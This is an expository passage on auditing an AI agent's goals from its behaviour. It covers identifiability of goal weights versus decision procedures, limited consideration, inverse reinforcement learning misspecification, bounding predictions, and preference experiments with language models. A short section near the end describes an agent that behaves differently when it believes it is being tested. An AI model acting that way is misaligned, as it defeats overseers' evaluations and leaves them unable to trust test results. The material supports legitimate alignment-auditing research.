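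### Fixed weights with a changing procedure

The same argument applies to weights that change with context. Suppose that the procedure exaggerates or understates each goal, perhaps because the agent pays more attention to some goals than to others. Let m₁(c) and m₂(c) be the factors by which it does this in context c. The log-odds of accepting a trade d are then

b (m₁(c) w₁(c) d₁ + m₂(c) w₂(c) d₂)

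An observer can infer only the product of each weight and its factor from these choices. In high-stakes public work, the software agent may have weights of (4, 1) and an undistorted procedure. Or its weights may still be (1, 1), as in low-stakes internal work, while its procedure exaggerates safety fourfold. Both accounts give the same probability for every possible trade.

This works for any weight rule with positive weights. For any fixed positive weights v₁ and v₂, setting each factor mₖ(c) to wₖ(c)/vₖ makes fixed weights with a changing procedure produce the same choices as changing weights with a fixed procedure in every context. Neither randomly assigning the agent to contexts nor observing all 1,024 of them would distinguish the two. The earlier test of fixed weights, which checks whether the ratio of two trades' log-odds is the same in every context, works only if the procedure treats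 all goals alike.

Both accounts predict the same choices in the contexts observed, but their predictions can differ when something changes the procedure. Suppose the agent's exchange rate is 4 during high-stakes public work, when a safety warning appears on the screen, and someone removes the warning. If the warning produced that rate by affecting only the agent's attention, the rate falls to 1. At precision 1 and a speed weight of 1, the agent then gives up 2 units of speed for a unit of safety 27% of the time. If the stakes had changed the weights themselves, the rate stays at 4 and the agent makes this trade 88% of the time.

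### Beliefs that look like weights

An agent's beliefs also affect how its weights turn into choices. Suppose a quick release gains the software agent 1 unit of speed but might cause an outage. The expected loss from an outage is 0.4 whether the agent gives it a weight of 4 and believes it is 10% likely, or gives it a weight of 1 and believes it is 40% likely. In both cases, with precision and the speed weight set to 1, the agent chooses the quick release 65% of the time.

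A change in beliefs can therefore look like a change in weights. An agent might always give outages a weight of 1, but think they are 10% likely in internal work and 40% likely in public work. It will then behave as if it were four times as averse to outages in public work.

An observer who can make the harm certain can tell the two explanations apart. If the quick release will definitely cause an outage, its net value is 1 − 4 = −3 for the agent with a weight of 4, which chooses it 5% of the time, while its net value is 1 − 1 = 0 for the agent with a weight of 1, which chooses it half the time.

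Economists know the general form of this problem as *state-dependent utility*. Let p(s) be the probability that the agent gives to state s of the world, and u(s, x) the value of option x in that state. The agent's evaluation of x is the sum of p(s)u(s, x) over all states. If q(s) is any other set of probabilities that gives no possible state a probability of zero, then

p(s) u(s, x) = q(s) × [p(s) u(s, x) / q(s)]

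so an agent with beliefs q and the values in square brackets would make exactly the same choices. The standard way to get a unique set of beliefs is to assume that a given result is worth the same in every state. This is the fixed-weights view again, with the state of the world as the context.

Offering the agent a bet doesn't avoid this assumption. We can infer how likely the agent thinks an outage is from the price it would pay for a prize it receives only if there is one, but only if the prize is worth as much to it after an outage as at any other time. Making the harm certain involves a similar assumption. An agent might care more about an outage it knows it is causing than about one it merely risks, and then the test would change the weight it was meant to measure.

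### Comparisons that are hard to make

Agents also make more mistakes when options are hard to compare. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, propose that the difficulty comes from having to weigh advantages against disadvantages. In their model, the probability of picking x over y depends on the ratio

r = w·(x − y) / (|w₁(x₁ − y₁)| + |w₂(x₂ − y₂)| + …)

The numerator is the overall difference in value, and the denominator is the sum of the absolute differences on each goal. If x is better on every goal that differs, r is 1 and the comparison is as easy as possible. If large advantages nearly cancel large disadvantages, r is close to 0 and the choice is close to random. The probability of choosing x is an increasing function G(r), with G(0) = 50%. In the simplest case of Shubatt and Yang's formula, G(r) = (1 + r)/2.

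An observer who fits the ordinary logit model to such an agent can infer the wrong weights. Suppose the agent's weights on safety and speed are always (1, 1). In internal work, it faces the trades (2, −1) and (3, −1), for which r is 1/3 and 1/2, so it accepts them 67% and 75% of the time. The log-odds are 0.69 and 1.10, and solving the two logit equations gives weights of about 0.41 on safety and 0.12 on speed, an exchange rate of 3.4. In public, it faces (1, −2) and (1, −3), and the same calculation gives a rate of 0.29. The observer would conclude that a public audience makes the agent care far less about safety, even though only the trades on offer changed.

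The observer could detect the mistake by using more varied trades. For the trade (2, −3) in internal work, the inferred weights predict that the agent accepts 61% of the time, but it accepts 40% of the time. In choices between two options, difficulty makes the agent less reliable but never makes it more likely to choose the worse option than the better one. The observer can therefore find the exchange rate by looking for trades that the agent accepts half the time. Shubatt and Yang prove that choices between pairs of options identify both the weights and G. The weights can be identified only up to a common scale, since doubling every weight leaves r unchanged.

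This also gives a way to tell difficulty apart from salience and focusing, the two rules in which the options on offer change the weights. The earlier release plans had scores of (12, 1) and (9, 3), so with base weights of (1, 1) the first plan is better by 1. The agent picks it 60% of the time if only difficulty matters, but 38% of the time under the salience rule. Focusing can also make the worse option more likely to be chosen. Suppose three goals have equal base weights, and option x is better by 3 on one but worse by 2 on each of the others, which makes it worse by 1 overall. The agent picks x 43% of the time if only difficulty matters. Under focusing, the weights become 3, 2 and 2, so x is ahead by 9 − 8 = 1 and the agent picks it 73% of the time.

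With more than two options, however, difficult comparisons can bias choices as well as make them noisier. In one of Shubatt and Yang's examples, the agent can't tell how x compares with y or z, but it can see that y is better than z. This raises its estimate of y but not of x, so it picks y even if x is the best. An observer looking for a weight rule would probably conclude that the presence of z had changed the agent's weights.

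The evidence for the model is fairly good. People were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves on repeated problems with the hardest trade-offs than on those with the easiest. The model captured 70% of the predictable variation in choices between options with several attributes, and over 90% in choices between lotteries or between payments at different dates. Adding its account of noise to leading models of lottery and payment choices improved their predictions by 10% to 22%. Shubatt and Yang also report that the model accounts for patterns in the effect of inferior options that existing context-dependent models can't capture.

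Shubatt and Yang also changed the apparent weights by changing the question. When people state what guaranteed sum a lottery is worth to them, they seem to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Shubatt and Yang attribute this to a procedure that pulls hard valuations towards the middle of the list of prices. They predicted that the pattern would reverse if people instead stated what chance of winning would make a lottery as good as a given sum, and it did. An observer who inferred weights separately from each questionnaire would find opposite attitudes to risk in the same population.

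### Goals that appear to have no weight

Suppose the software agent seems to ignore safety in internal work. Safety may have no weight for it there. Or the plans on offer may always have been equally safe, in which case the safety weight is always multiplied by a difference of zero, and a weight of 0 fits the choices as well as a weight of 100. Or safer plans may have been available, but the agent never considered them.

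Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, study choices when the analyst knows which options exist but not which ones each person chose from. For example, a student may have applied to only a few colleges, and a shopper may not have heard of every computer on sale. Someone who considers only one option reveals nothing about their preferences by choosing it. If a person considers at least three of five options, their choice could be any of their three favourites.

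If an agent sometimes fails to consider a plan, a large weight can look like zero. Suppose the agent's weights are (4, 1) and its precision is 1, but it considers a safer plan only 28% of the time. The table compares this agent with one that considers every plan but gives safety no weight.

| The other plan | Safety weight 0, always considered | Safety weight 4, considered 28% of the time |
|---|---|---|
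| 1 unit safer, 1 unit slower | 27% | 27% |
| 1 unit safer, equally fast | 50% | 27% |
| 1 unit safer, 3 units faster | 95% | 28% |

The last row is the most useful test, because a low weight on one goal can't explain why an agent would often pass up a plan that is better on every goal. An observer who had only the first row would see no sign that safety mattered, even though prompting the agent to look at the safer plan would make the agent accept it 95% of the time instead of 27%.

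Barseghyan and colleagues found this kind of neglect in data on car insurance. More than three in four households chose collision deductibles that the model could explain only if the households hadn't considered every option. Earlier researchers had assumed that people considered all of them, and some had estimated levels of risk aversion that seemed implausibly high. Once Barseghyan and colleagues allowed for limited consideration, low risk aversion could explain the data, and at least a quarter of households were effectively indifferent to risk. Some households may have had low deductibles because they overlooked the high ones or were never quoted them, rather than because they put a large weight on avoiding risk.

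### Small errors in the assumed procedure

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the preprint of a 2026 journal paper, work out when a nearly correct model of how an agent chooses sequences of actions gives nearly correct weights. If the agent's choices are noisy and the observer is wrong only about their precision, the inferred reward still ranks every policy correctly. This matches the result for single choices, where precision cancels out of the exchange rate. For the two standard models of noisy choice, an error about precision is also the only kind that never affects the ranking. If the observer assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, any error in the model can make the ranking wrong.

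They then ask whether the inferred reward stays close to the true one when the observer's error is small. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when the rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite ways. For some rewards, any error about the agent's discount factor or about where its actions lead, however small, can make this distance nearly 0.5 or more. At 0.5, the two rewards are almost unrelated.

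In the earlier example of careful and quick work, the log-odds of careful work were γw₁ − w₂. The agent had a discount factor γ of 0.5 and worked carefully 73% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 1. If the observer thinks that γ is 0.51, weights of (200, 101) fit perfectly, since 0.51 × 200 − 101 = 1. But with the true discount factor, they give 0.5 × 200 − 101 = −1, so an agent with these weights would work carefully only 27% of the time. If the observer thinks that γ is 0.501, weights of (2,000, 1,001) give the same two results.

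This worst case, however, depends on very large weights that almost cancel. An observer who has reason to believe that neither weight exceeds 10 can rule them out. An error of 0.01 in the discount factor then changes the log-odds by at most 0.1, enough to turn a probability of 73% into 71%. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee without showing that typical errors are large.

Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small errors in the observed policy. Every observer makes such errors when estimating the policy from a limited sample. They note that their proof relies on agents with very weak preferences. An agent that works carefully 50.2% of the time and one that does so 49.8% of the time have opposite preferences, and a tiny error can lead an observer to mistake one for the other. An observer who assumes that the agent has reasonably strong preferences avoids this problem.

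Using the wrong kind of discounting may be more serious in practice. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. Joining costs 1, exercising costs 16, and the later benefit is worth 30. The person discounts hyperbolically, dividing a reward t steps away by 1 + t instead of multiplying it by the usual γᵗ, and behavioural scientists think this describes people better. Before joining, the plan to join and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so they join. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home without exercising.

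The rewards never changed, but the person seems to value fitness more than effort before joining and less afterwards. An observer who assumed ordinary discounting and no mistakes would have to conclude that the person didn't mind paying for the membership, or even enjoyed it. Someone with the same rewards who foresaw their own change of mind wouldn't join at all. Skalse and Abate prove that even an observer who knows an agent discounts this way can't generally infer enough about its reward to identify the best policy for it.

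### Independent evidence about the procedure

One reply to the third view is that the observer can infer the procedure from evidence other than the same choices. They can check which files the software agent opened before it chose a plan, or ask it how likely it thought an outage was. Shubatt and Yang modeled the difficulty of comparisons and found that people took longer and were less certain of their answers when the model classed a comparison as hard. An observer can use response time and certainty to tell whether an agent found a choice hard or had changed its priorities.

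Armstrong and Mindermann could answer that opening files and reporting beliefs are also behaviour, so some decision procedure will fit them whatever the agent's goals. That is true, but observing this behaviour makes the required assumptions much easier to accept. If the agent never opened the file describing a safer plan, we only have to assume that it couldn't judge a plan it hadn't read. Armstrong and Mindermann allow such assumptions. They point out that people routinely judge what others want, and often agree, so people must share assumptions about what counts as a reasonable decision. They call these *normative assumptions* and suggest looking for the smallest set that would let an observer infer the rest from data.

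This reply works well for beliefs and overlooked options, where there is a fact about the procedure to discover, but less well for attention. The observer may be able to show that the software agent spends four times as long on safety when its work is public. That would not settle whether the agent is exaggerating safety or really cares more about it in public. Under the salience and focusing rules, extra attention to a goal is extra weight on it. To call the attention a distortion, the observer needs a standard for how much attention safety deserves. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is, and the comparison seems to fit best here.

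### Estimating the procedure and the weights together

The other reply is that an observer can estimate the weights and the decision procedure together by assuming the procedure's general form and leaving its details open. This works in Shubatt and Yang's model, where two-option choices determine both the weights and how mistakes depend on difficulty. The result depends on the assumed form being right. For example, their main model assumes that a goal makes comparisons harder only in proportion to its weight, but they acknowledge that some goals may be harder to trade off for other reasons.

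According to Skalse and Abate, experiments by Chan and colleagues in 2021 confirmed that wrong models of an agent's decision procedure can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the models improve. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the procedure from data in 2019 but ran into serious practical difficulties.

An observer can also study the procedure separately by using tasks in which they already know the weights. Shubatt and Yang did this in experiments on options with several attributes by telling people how much each attribute was worth. Any departure from the best choice then had to come from the procedure. An observer could likewise tell the software agent to value a unit of safety and a unit of speed equally. If it then accepted the trade (2, −1) 73% of the time and (1, −2) 27% of the time, the observer would know that its precision was 1 and that it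 distorted neither goal.

To use this result elsewhere, the observer has to assume that the procedure stays the same when the context changes. If it does, the exchange rate of 4 in high-stakes public work means the agent's weights there have a ratio of 4 to 1. If high stakes also make the procedure count safety at twice its weight, the true ratio is 2 to 1. The observer could repeat the test in high-stakes public work, but an agent that has been told what everything is worth may decide differently from one that has to rely on its own priorities.

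## The view that auditors should bound predictions instead of finding the weights

An auditor may not need to know the software agent's weights. In practice, the auditor needs to predict whether the agent will choose the safer plan in untested situations, which is sometimes possible without knowing why it would. According to the fourth view, the auditor should keep every account that fits the observed choices, predict only what all of them imply, and report the range where their predictions differ.

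Bounding predictions avoids part of the dispute about decision procedures. High stakes may increase the weight the agent gives to safety, or may only draw its attention to safety. If both accounts give the same choice probabilities, a range that includes one account's predictions also includes the other's. The auditor gives up a claim about what the agent wants in return for a more reliable claim about what it will do. That may be worthwhile, because *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) describes inferring goals from behaviour as a leading proposal for checking deployed AI systems, and warns that such monitoring can guarantee no more than behaviour reveals.

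### Bounds for stakes and audience

The agent's safety-to-speed rate was 1 in low-stakes internal work and 4 in high-stakes public work. If the weights can change in any way from one context to another, these observations put no limit on the rate in high-stakes internal work.

Now assume that neither higher stakes nor a public audience ever lowers the weight of safety relative to speed. Then the unobserved rate for high-stakes internal work can't be below the rate for low-stakes internal work, which is 1, or above the rate for high-stakes public work, which is 4.

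With precision and the speed weight both at 1, this range gives the following predictions about a plan that gains 1 unit of safety:

- If it costs 5 units of speed, the agent accepts it between 2% and 27% of the time. An agent that made no mistakes would always refuse.
- If it costs 0.5 units, the agent accepts it between 62% and 97% of the time. An agent that made no mistakes would always accept.
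- If it costs 3 units, acceptance could be anywhere from 12% to 73%, so the auditor can't predict even the more likely choice.

Suppose the auditor then observes low-stakes public work and finds a rate of 2. This doesn't narrow the range for high-stakes internal work, because any rate from 1 to 4 still fits the assumption. The new observation helps only if the auditor also assumes something about how the two effects combine.

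| Assumption, given a rate of 2 in low-stakes public work | Rate in high-stakes internal work | Accepts a loss of 3 units of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither weight is negative | 0 or more | 5% to nearly 100% |
| Neither stakes nor audience lowers the rate | 1 to 4 | 12% to 73% |
| Also, a public audience multiplies the rate at least as much when stakes are high | 1 to 2 | 12% to 27% |
| Stakes and audience multiply the rate independently | 2 | 27% |

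The assumption in the third row is much weaker than the one in the fourth, but it is enough to predict that the agent will usually refuse.

The same method works with more features, though each observation may narrow the range in only a few contexts. Suppose turning on any of ten two-valued features never lowers the rate, and the auditor observes a rate of 1 with all ten off and 4 with all ten on. The rate in the other 1,022 contexts must then be between 1 and 4. If the auditor next finds a rate of 2 with only five particular features on, the rate must be at least 2 when those five and some others are on, and at most 2 when only some of those five are on. That narrows the range in 60 contexts and leaves it unchanged in 961.

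### Preferences that every account shares

Researchers who help people make complicated decisions use the same idea within a single context. *Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations* (2012) defines an option as *necessarily preferred* to another if it is at least as good under every value function that fits the person's stated preferences, and *possibly preferred* if this holds under at least one such function.

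Suppose the software agent also cares about economy, never makes mistakes, and accepts a loss of 2 units of speed for 1 of safety and a loss of 1 unit of economy for 1 of speed. Its weights on safety, speed and economy must then satisfy w₁ ≥ 2w₂ and w₂ ≥ w₃. Together these imply w₁ ≥ 2w₃, so the agent will give up 2 units of economy for 1 of safety, even though nobody has offered it that trade. We can't tell from these choices whether it would give up 3. With many goals and many observed choices, finding the lowest and highest value of a trade over all the weights that fit is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) solves such programs for each pair of options.

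Economists do something similar for whole populations, without assuming a weighted sum. Kitamura and Stoye (2019), in *Nonparametric Counterfactuals in Random Utility Models*, derive the tightest possible bounds on what shoppers will buy at prices the economist has never observed. A predicted pattern of demand falls within the bounds if and only if some population of consistent shoppers could have produced both it and the observed purchases.

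*Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified* (2022) illustrates the method with a small example. Seven consistent types of shopper could have made the past purchases, and the new budget has three regions, so there are 21 combinations of type and region. Consistency rules out some of these, because shoppers who made one particular past choice can pick from only two regions, and shoppers who made another can pick from only one. The economist doesn't know how common each type is, but the shares have to add up to the observed purchases, so a linear program gives the lowest and highest average demand. According to *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, Charles Manski used linear programs in the same way to bound the choices people would make from sets of options they hadn't been offered.

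### Bounds when beliefs are unknown

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) apply this approach to AI systems in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They treat the agent's utility as observed and its beliefs as unknown, which is the reverse of the problem of inferring goal weights.

Bellot and colleagues study an agent with a *world model*, a set of cause-and-effect equations it uses to work out what each decision would lead to. The agent picks the decision with the highest expected utility, where the utility Y lies between 0 and 1. An observer sees the agent's decisions, the circumstances and the resulting utility in one environment. They assume the agent is *grounded* in that environment, meaning its beliefs about the effects of each decision match the real effects. Someone then changes the environment by forcing a variable Z to take the value z, and the observer wants to predict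 what the agent will do.

Grounding doesn't settle this, because two world models can be identical for the original environment but differ for the changed one. Bellot and colleagues call the agent *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision under every world model that fits, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. Weak predictability is enough for a safety guarantee if the decision ruled out is the dangerous one.

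Their first theorem gives the exact condition. Let c be what the agent sees before it decides. For each decision d, let q(d) be the probability that c and z occur together in the original environment when the agent takes d, let u(d) be the average utility in those cases, and let r(d) be the probability that Z has some value other than z. The observer can rule out a decision d* if and only if there is another decision d for which

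q(d) u(d) / (q(d) + r(d)) > (q(d*) u(d*) + r(d*)) / (q(d*) + r(d*))

The left side is the lowest expected utility that the agent could attach to d after the change, and the right side is the highest that it could attach to d*. Forcing Z to a value it already had makes no difference, so the observer can infer what the agent expects in the cases where Z was already z. These cases contribute the product of q and u on each side. Z had some other value with probability r, and the agent could believe anything about how those cases would turn out after the change. The left side gives those cases a utility of 0, and the right side gives them 1. Both denominators allow for the possibility that all of them would also come to look like c.

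If the agent sees nothing before deciding, both denominators equal 1, which simplifies the calculation. In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Z describes a patient's blood pressure, and 40% of patients in the original environment have Z = 1. All of the patients with Z = 1 do well on treatment 1, but only half do well on treatment 0. The AI must then treat patients who also take a second drug, which sets Z to 1 for all of them.

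The expected utility of treatment 1 is between 0.4 and 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, and that of treatment 0 is between 0.2 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The AI's preference for treatment 1 over treatment 0 could therefore be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and its preference for treatment 0 over treatment 1 could be as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both lower bounds are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues give two world models that fit the same data. In one, treatment 1 works for 80% of patients on the second drug and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%.

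The outcome depends heavily on how often the new condition occurred in the original environment. If a share p of patients had Z = 1 and the success rates among them stayed at 100% and 50%, the AI would definitely choose treatment 1 if p > 0.5p + (1 − p), which simplifies to p > 2/3.

Bellot and colleagues also show that the bounds become tighter if the agent is grounded in several environments, because the observer can use the best bound from each. If the observer knows only that some part of the environment has changed, but not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision. Small errors in the agent's beliefs widen the bounds. When its probabilities may differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in total variation, a standard measure of the distance between distributions, the bounds of −0.4 and −0.8 become −0.55 and −0.88.

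A capable agent's beliefs may be easier to infer than this suggests. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) prove in *General agents need world models* that an agent able to generalize to tasks with many steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can extract this model from its policy. But *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that if the agent doesn't perform well enough on some set of reachable goals, its policy also fits a model that differs from the true one.

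### From unknown beliefs to unknown weights

The test for ruling out a decision carries over directly. Let W be the set of weights that fit the observed choices and the auditor's assumptions. An agent that makes no mistakes will refuse y when x is available if

min over w in W of w·(x − y) > 0

However, the formula in Bellot and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply when the weights vary with context. It bounds predictions using the utility of cases observed in the original environment, and changing the weights would change that utility.

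Bellot and colleagues can bound the two decisions separately, since the agent's beliefs about one needn't limit its beliefs about the other. The auditor should instead bound the difference between the two options, because the same weights apply to both. This can show which option is better even when separate bounds can't. For example, with a speed weight of 1 and a safety weight w₁ between 1 and 4, the release plan that scored (12, 1) on safety and speed is worth between 13 and 49, and the plan that scored (9, 3) is worth between 12 and 39. These ranges overlap, so they don't show which plan is better. But the first plan's value minus the second's is 3w₁ − 2, which is between 1 and 10, so the first plan is always better.

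Bellot and colleagues briefly consider an agent whose real goal differs from the observed utility. Suppose the medical AI pursues its own idea of health, and any outcome that is good by the observed measure has at least a 90% chance of being good by the AI's measure too. The two bounds then fall to −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, both bounds fall to −1, the lowest possible value, and behaviour gives no information. The same is true for an auditor who allows the weights to change in any way between contexts.

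### Sets of weights that fit

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning call the set of rewards that fit an agent's behaviour the *feasible set* or *consistent reward set*. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) defines it both for an agent that always acts optimally and for one that falls short of the optimum by an amount within a known range. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), earlier work showed that adding the behaviour of suboptimal agents to that of an optimal agent can shrink the set.

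If the reward is a weighted sum and the agent makes no mistakes, the set has a simple shape. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, show that each preference for a path B over a path A requires

w·(Φ(B) − Φ(A)) > 0

where Φ adds up the discounted scores on each goal along the path. Each such inequality cuts the space of possible weights in two and discards one half. If the software agent accepts a loss of 2 units of speed for a unit of safety and refuses a loss of 5, the remaining weights form a wedge with exchange rates between 2 and 5.

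Finding the exact weights inside the wedge may be unnecessary. Brown and colleagues look for the shortest test of whether a robot's goals lead it to act as a person would want. In one example, a robot crosses an island where reaching a green square is worth 50, each white square is worth -1 and each blue square (water) is worth -50. Two questions are enough to test any robot that makes no mistakes and cares only about these features: whether it would rather finish than wander over more white squares, and whether it prefers white squares to blue. In a driving simulation, they first asked a simulated person 100 questions to learn what that person wanted. Six of those questions were enough to classify other agents with perfect accuracy. In a pilot study with real people's answers, a test reached 72% accuracy.

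They also prove that a tester who can build any environment needs only two environments to check a robot approximately in all environments that share the same states and reward. The result requires the reward to be the same everywhere. If the weights change with context, each context has its own wedge, and passing the test in one context doesn't show that the robot would pass in another unless the auditor assumes some link between them, such as that higher stakes never lower the rate.

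### Choosing the next test

The most useful test is one for which the remaining accounts predict different choices. For the software agent, that means testing high-stakes work without a public audience, to separate the effect of stakes from that of audience. If high-stakes tests are too risky, the auditor can test low-stakes public work instead, but will then have to assume how the two effects combine.

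Within a context, the auditor should offer trades close to the point where the agent would be indifferent. If the most speed the agent would give up for a unit of safety is somewhere between 1 and 4 units, asking it to give up 0.5 or 5 would reveal nothing new about its weights, provided it made no mistakes. Asking for 2 would rule out half the range on a log scale. If the agent accepts, the auditor should next ask for about 2.8, and five such tests would find the maximum to within about 4%.

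Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, prove a related result for an observer who can only watch. A doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient who may be having a heart attack. If treating a healthy patient costs c and failing to treat a heart attack costs 1 − c, the best policy is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. A doctor with a threshold of 0.2 therefore regards a missed heart attack as four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. To estimate c to within ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

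m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

decisions, where p_c measures how common patients near the threshold are. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p_c = 1, and 74 decisions give an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence. If patients near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes 738. If every diagnosis is certain, no number of decisions is enough, because all doctors treat the obvious heart attacks and send the healthy patients home. An error of 0.05 can also matter more than it seems to, since thresholds of 0.15 and 0.25 correspond to exchange rates of about 5.7 and 3.

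Laidlaw and Russell suggest estimating c separately for different groups, for example to check whether a doctor treats insured and uninsured patients by the same standard. An auditor could do this for each observed context. Laidlaw and Russell also allow for doctors who ignore some of the evidence. If the observer doesn't know which evidence a doctor ignores, the number of decisions needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so halving the error takes four times as many decisions.

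A single choice by a noisy agent rules out little. At precision 1 and a speed weight of 1, an agent with a rate of 1 would still accept a loss of 2 units of speed 27% of the time. The auditor should therefore repeat each offer. If the agent accepts this one in 15 of 20 independent trials, its rate is probably above 2, because an agent with a rate of 2 or less would accept that often at most 2% of the time, whatever its precision. Brown and colleagues similarly warn about tests based on a robot's actions, because the robot may act differently the next time it is in the same state.

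The auditor should also vary the size and direction of the trade. Changing how much speed the agent must give up for each unit of safety lets the auditor estimate the exchange rate separately from precision, as in the earlier examples. If the auditor reverses an offer, an agent that accepts (1, −2) 70% of the time should accept (−1, 2) 30% of the time. If it accepts both 70% of the time, it may tend to accept whatever the auditor proposes.

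### Whether the bounds are too wide to use

One objection is that an auditor who reports "between 12% and 73%" hasn't helped anyone decide. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) raises this problem for medical decisions, where bounds can be too conservative to recommend any treatment. Having more treatments to choose from often makes this worse. The paper notes that extra assumptions or outside data can narrow the bounds.

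Even wide bounds can settle a decision. Suppose a company loses 10 whenever the agent, working on important internal systems, turns down a safer plan that is 3 units slower. The agent does this between 27% and 88% of the time, so the expected loss per decision is between 2.7 and 8.8. If supervising the agent prevents the loss, the company should do it at a cost of 2 but not at a cost of 9. The bounds leave the decision open only if supervision costs between 2.7 and 8.8. In that range, a company that judges each policy by its worst case would supervise. It could also pay for a test in the missing context.

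A Bayesian auditor would replace the range with a probability distribution. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) does this for language models. It starts with a bell curve over the possible reward weights and updates it on the model's outputs, and the updated distribution shows how much ambiguity remains. This gives more definite answers, but where the data don't distinguish between accounts, the answers come from the starting distribution. For example, the chance that the software agent's rate exceeds 3 is 33% if the rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 4, but 21% if it is equally likely to be anywhere in that range on a log scale. More choices from the two original contexts wouldn't reduce the difference between these figures.

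A more serious weakness of bounds is that the assumptions behind them can be false. For example, a public audience might make the agent hurry because customers are waiting. If high stakes multiply its rate by 8 and a public audience halves it, both original observations still hold, but the rate in high-stakes internal work is 8. The agent would then accept a loss of 5 units of speed 95% of the time, although the bounds allowed at most 27%. A test in low-stakes public work would find a rate of 0.5 and show that the assumption was wrong. A rate between 1 and 4 would have been consistent with the assumption but would not have proved it.

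### Being tested as a context

An agent may also behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. Being tested is then a feature of the context, like stakes or audience, but an ordinary test can't vary it because it is present in every test. The auditor could observe all 1,024 combinations of the other ten features and still never observe the agent when it believes that nobody is testing it.

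Bounds can still help if the auditor assumes which way testing shifts the weights. Suppose tests show a rate of 2 in high-stakes internal work, and being tested never lowers the weight of safety relative to speed. The rate in real work is then at most 2, and could be as low as 0. The auditor can still predict that the agent will usually refuse to give up 3 units of speed for a unit of safety. But the auditor can no longer predict that it will give up 0.5, the prediction someone worried about safety would most want to rely on.

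Records of real work could supply the missing observations, as long as the agent doesn't treat monitoring as another test. A test that the agent mistook for real work would also supply them, but the auditor would need evidence of the mistake, and asking the agent would reveal the test.

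## Whether weights inferred in one setting predict choices in another

To use any of these methods on a real AI system, an auditor needs to know whether anyone can separate the system's goal weights from its decision procedure well enough to be useful. The auditor also needs to know whether the weights transfer, meaning that weights inferred in one setting predict choices in another without refitting.

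The four views answer these two questions differently. If an agent has one fixed set of weights, they should transfer to every setting. If its weights follow a rule, the rule should transfer even where the weights change. If choices can't separate weights from procedure, a prediction may fail in a new setting only because the procedure is different there. An auditor who reports bounds doesn't need to separate the two, but still has to assume some link between the settings. Three 2026 experiments on language models give some evidence on both questions.

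### Held-out choices and held-out contexts

Researchers usually check inferred weights by fitting them to some of the choices and predicting the rest. This shows whether the weights describe the agent or only the noise in the sample, but not whether they predict choices in other contexts, because the predicted choices come from the same contexts as the fitted ones.

For example, the three rules about stakes and audience that fitted the software agent's record would score the same on held-out choices from the two observed contexts. To tell the rules apart, a researcher has to hold out a whole context, such as high-stakes internal work.

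A held-out context can be the same game with different payoffs, a different game, or, furthest from the original, a game when the original was a questionnaire. One experiment covers all three.

### Inferring weights and procedure together

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had three models play three games against a scripted partner. The models were Google's Gemma 4 31B, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B. A game lasts one to five rounds, and in each round both players receive 10 tokens and pick a whole number from 0 to 10.

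- **Public goods game:** The number is a contribution. Each token contributed costs the player more than it returns, but the partner gains enough for the two together to come out ahead (unless the scenario converts the players' earnings at unequal rates).
- **Collective-risk dilemma:** The number is again a contribution. If the two contributions add up to less than a threshold, both players may lose part of what they kept.
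- **Common-pool resource dilemma:** The number is the effort spent on extracting from a shared stock, which regrows but collapses if it falls too low.

Each game also has an environmental outcome, which adds nothing to either player's earnings. The prompt gives the partner's rule in advance, so the observer doesn't have to guess what the model believes about its partner.

Let X be the model's total earnings, Y the partner's, and E the environmental outcome. Apart from a constant factor, the value of a result is

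U = w₁[(1 − a)X + aY] − w₂|X − Y| + w₃E

Here w₁ is the weight on money and a is the share of that weight placed on the partner's money. The weight on equality, w₂, is negative for a model that prefers inequality, and w₃ is the weight on the environment. Choices don't determine the overall scale of the weights, so Abels and colleagues require w₁ + |w₂| + w₃ = 1.

Five more numbers describe the decision procedure. Precision and the discount factor work as before. The planning parameter ω is the probability that the model considers only the current round instead of all the remaining ones. A repetition bias makes it more or less likely to pick its previous number again. Finally, with probability ε the model lapses and picks one of the 11 numbers at random. The probability of picking the number n is

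P(n) = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω)P_all(n) + ωP_one(n)] + ε/11

where P_all and P_one are logit probabilities, including the repetition bias, for a model that plans over all remaining rounds and one that considers only the current round.

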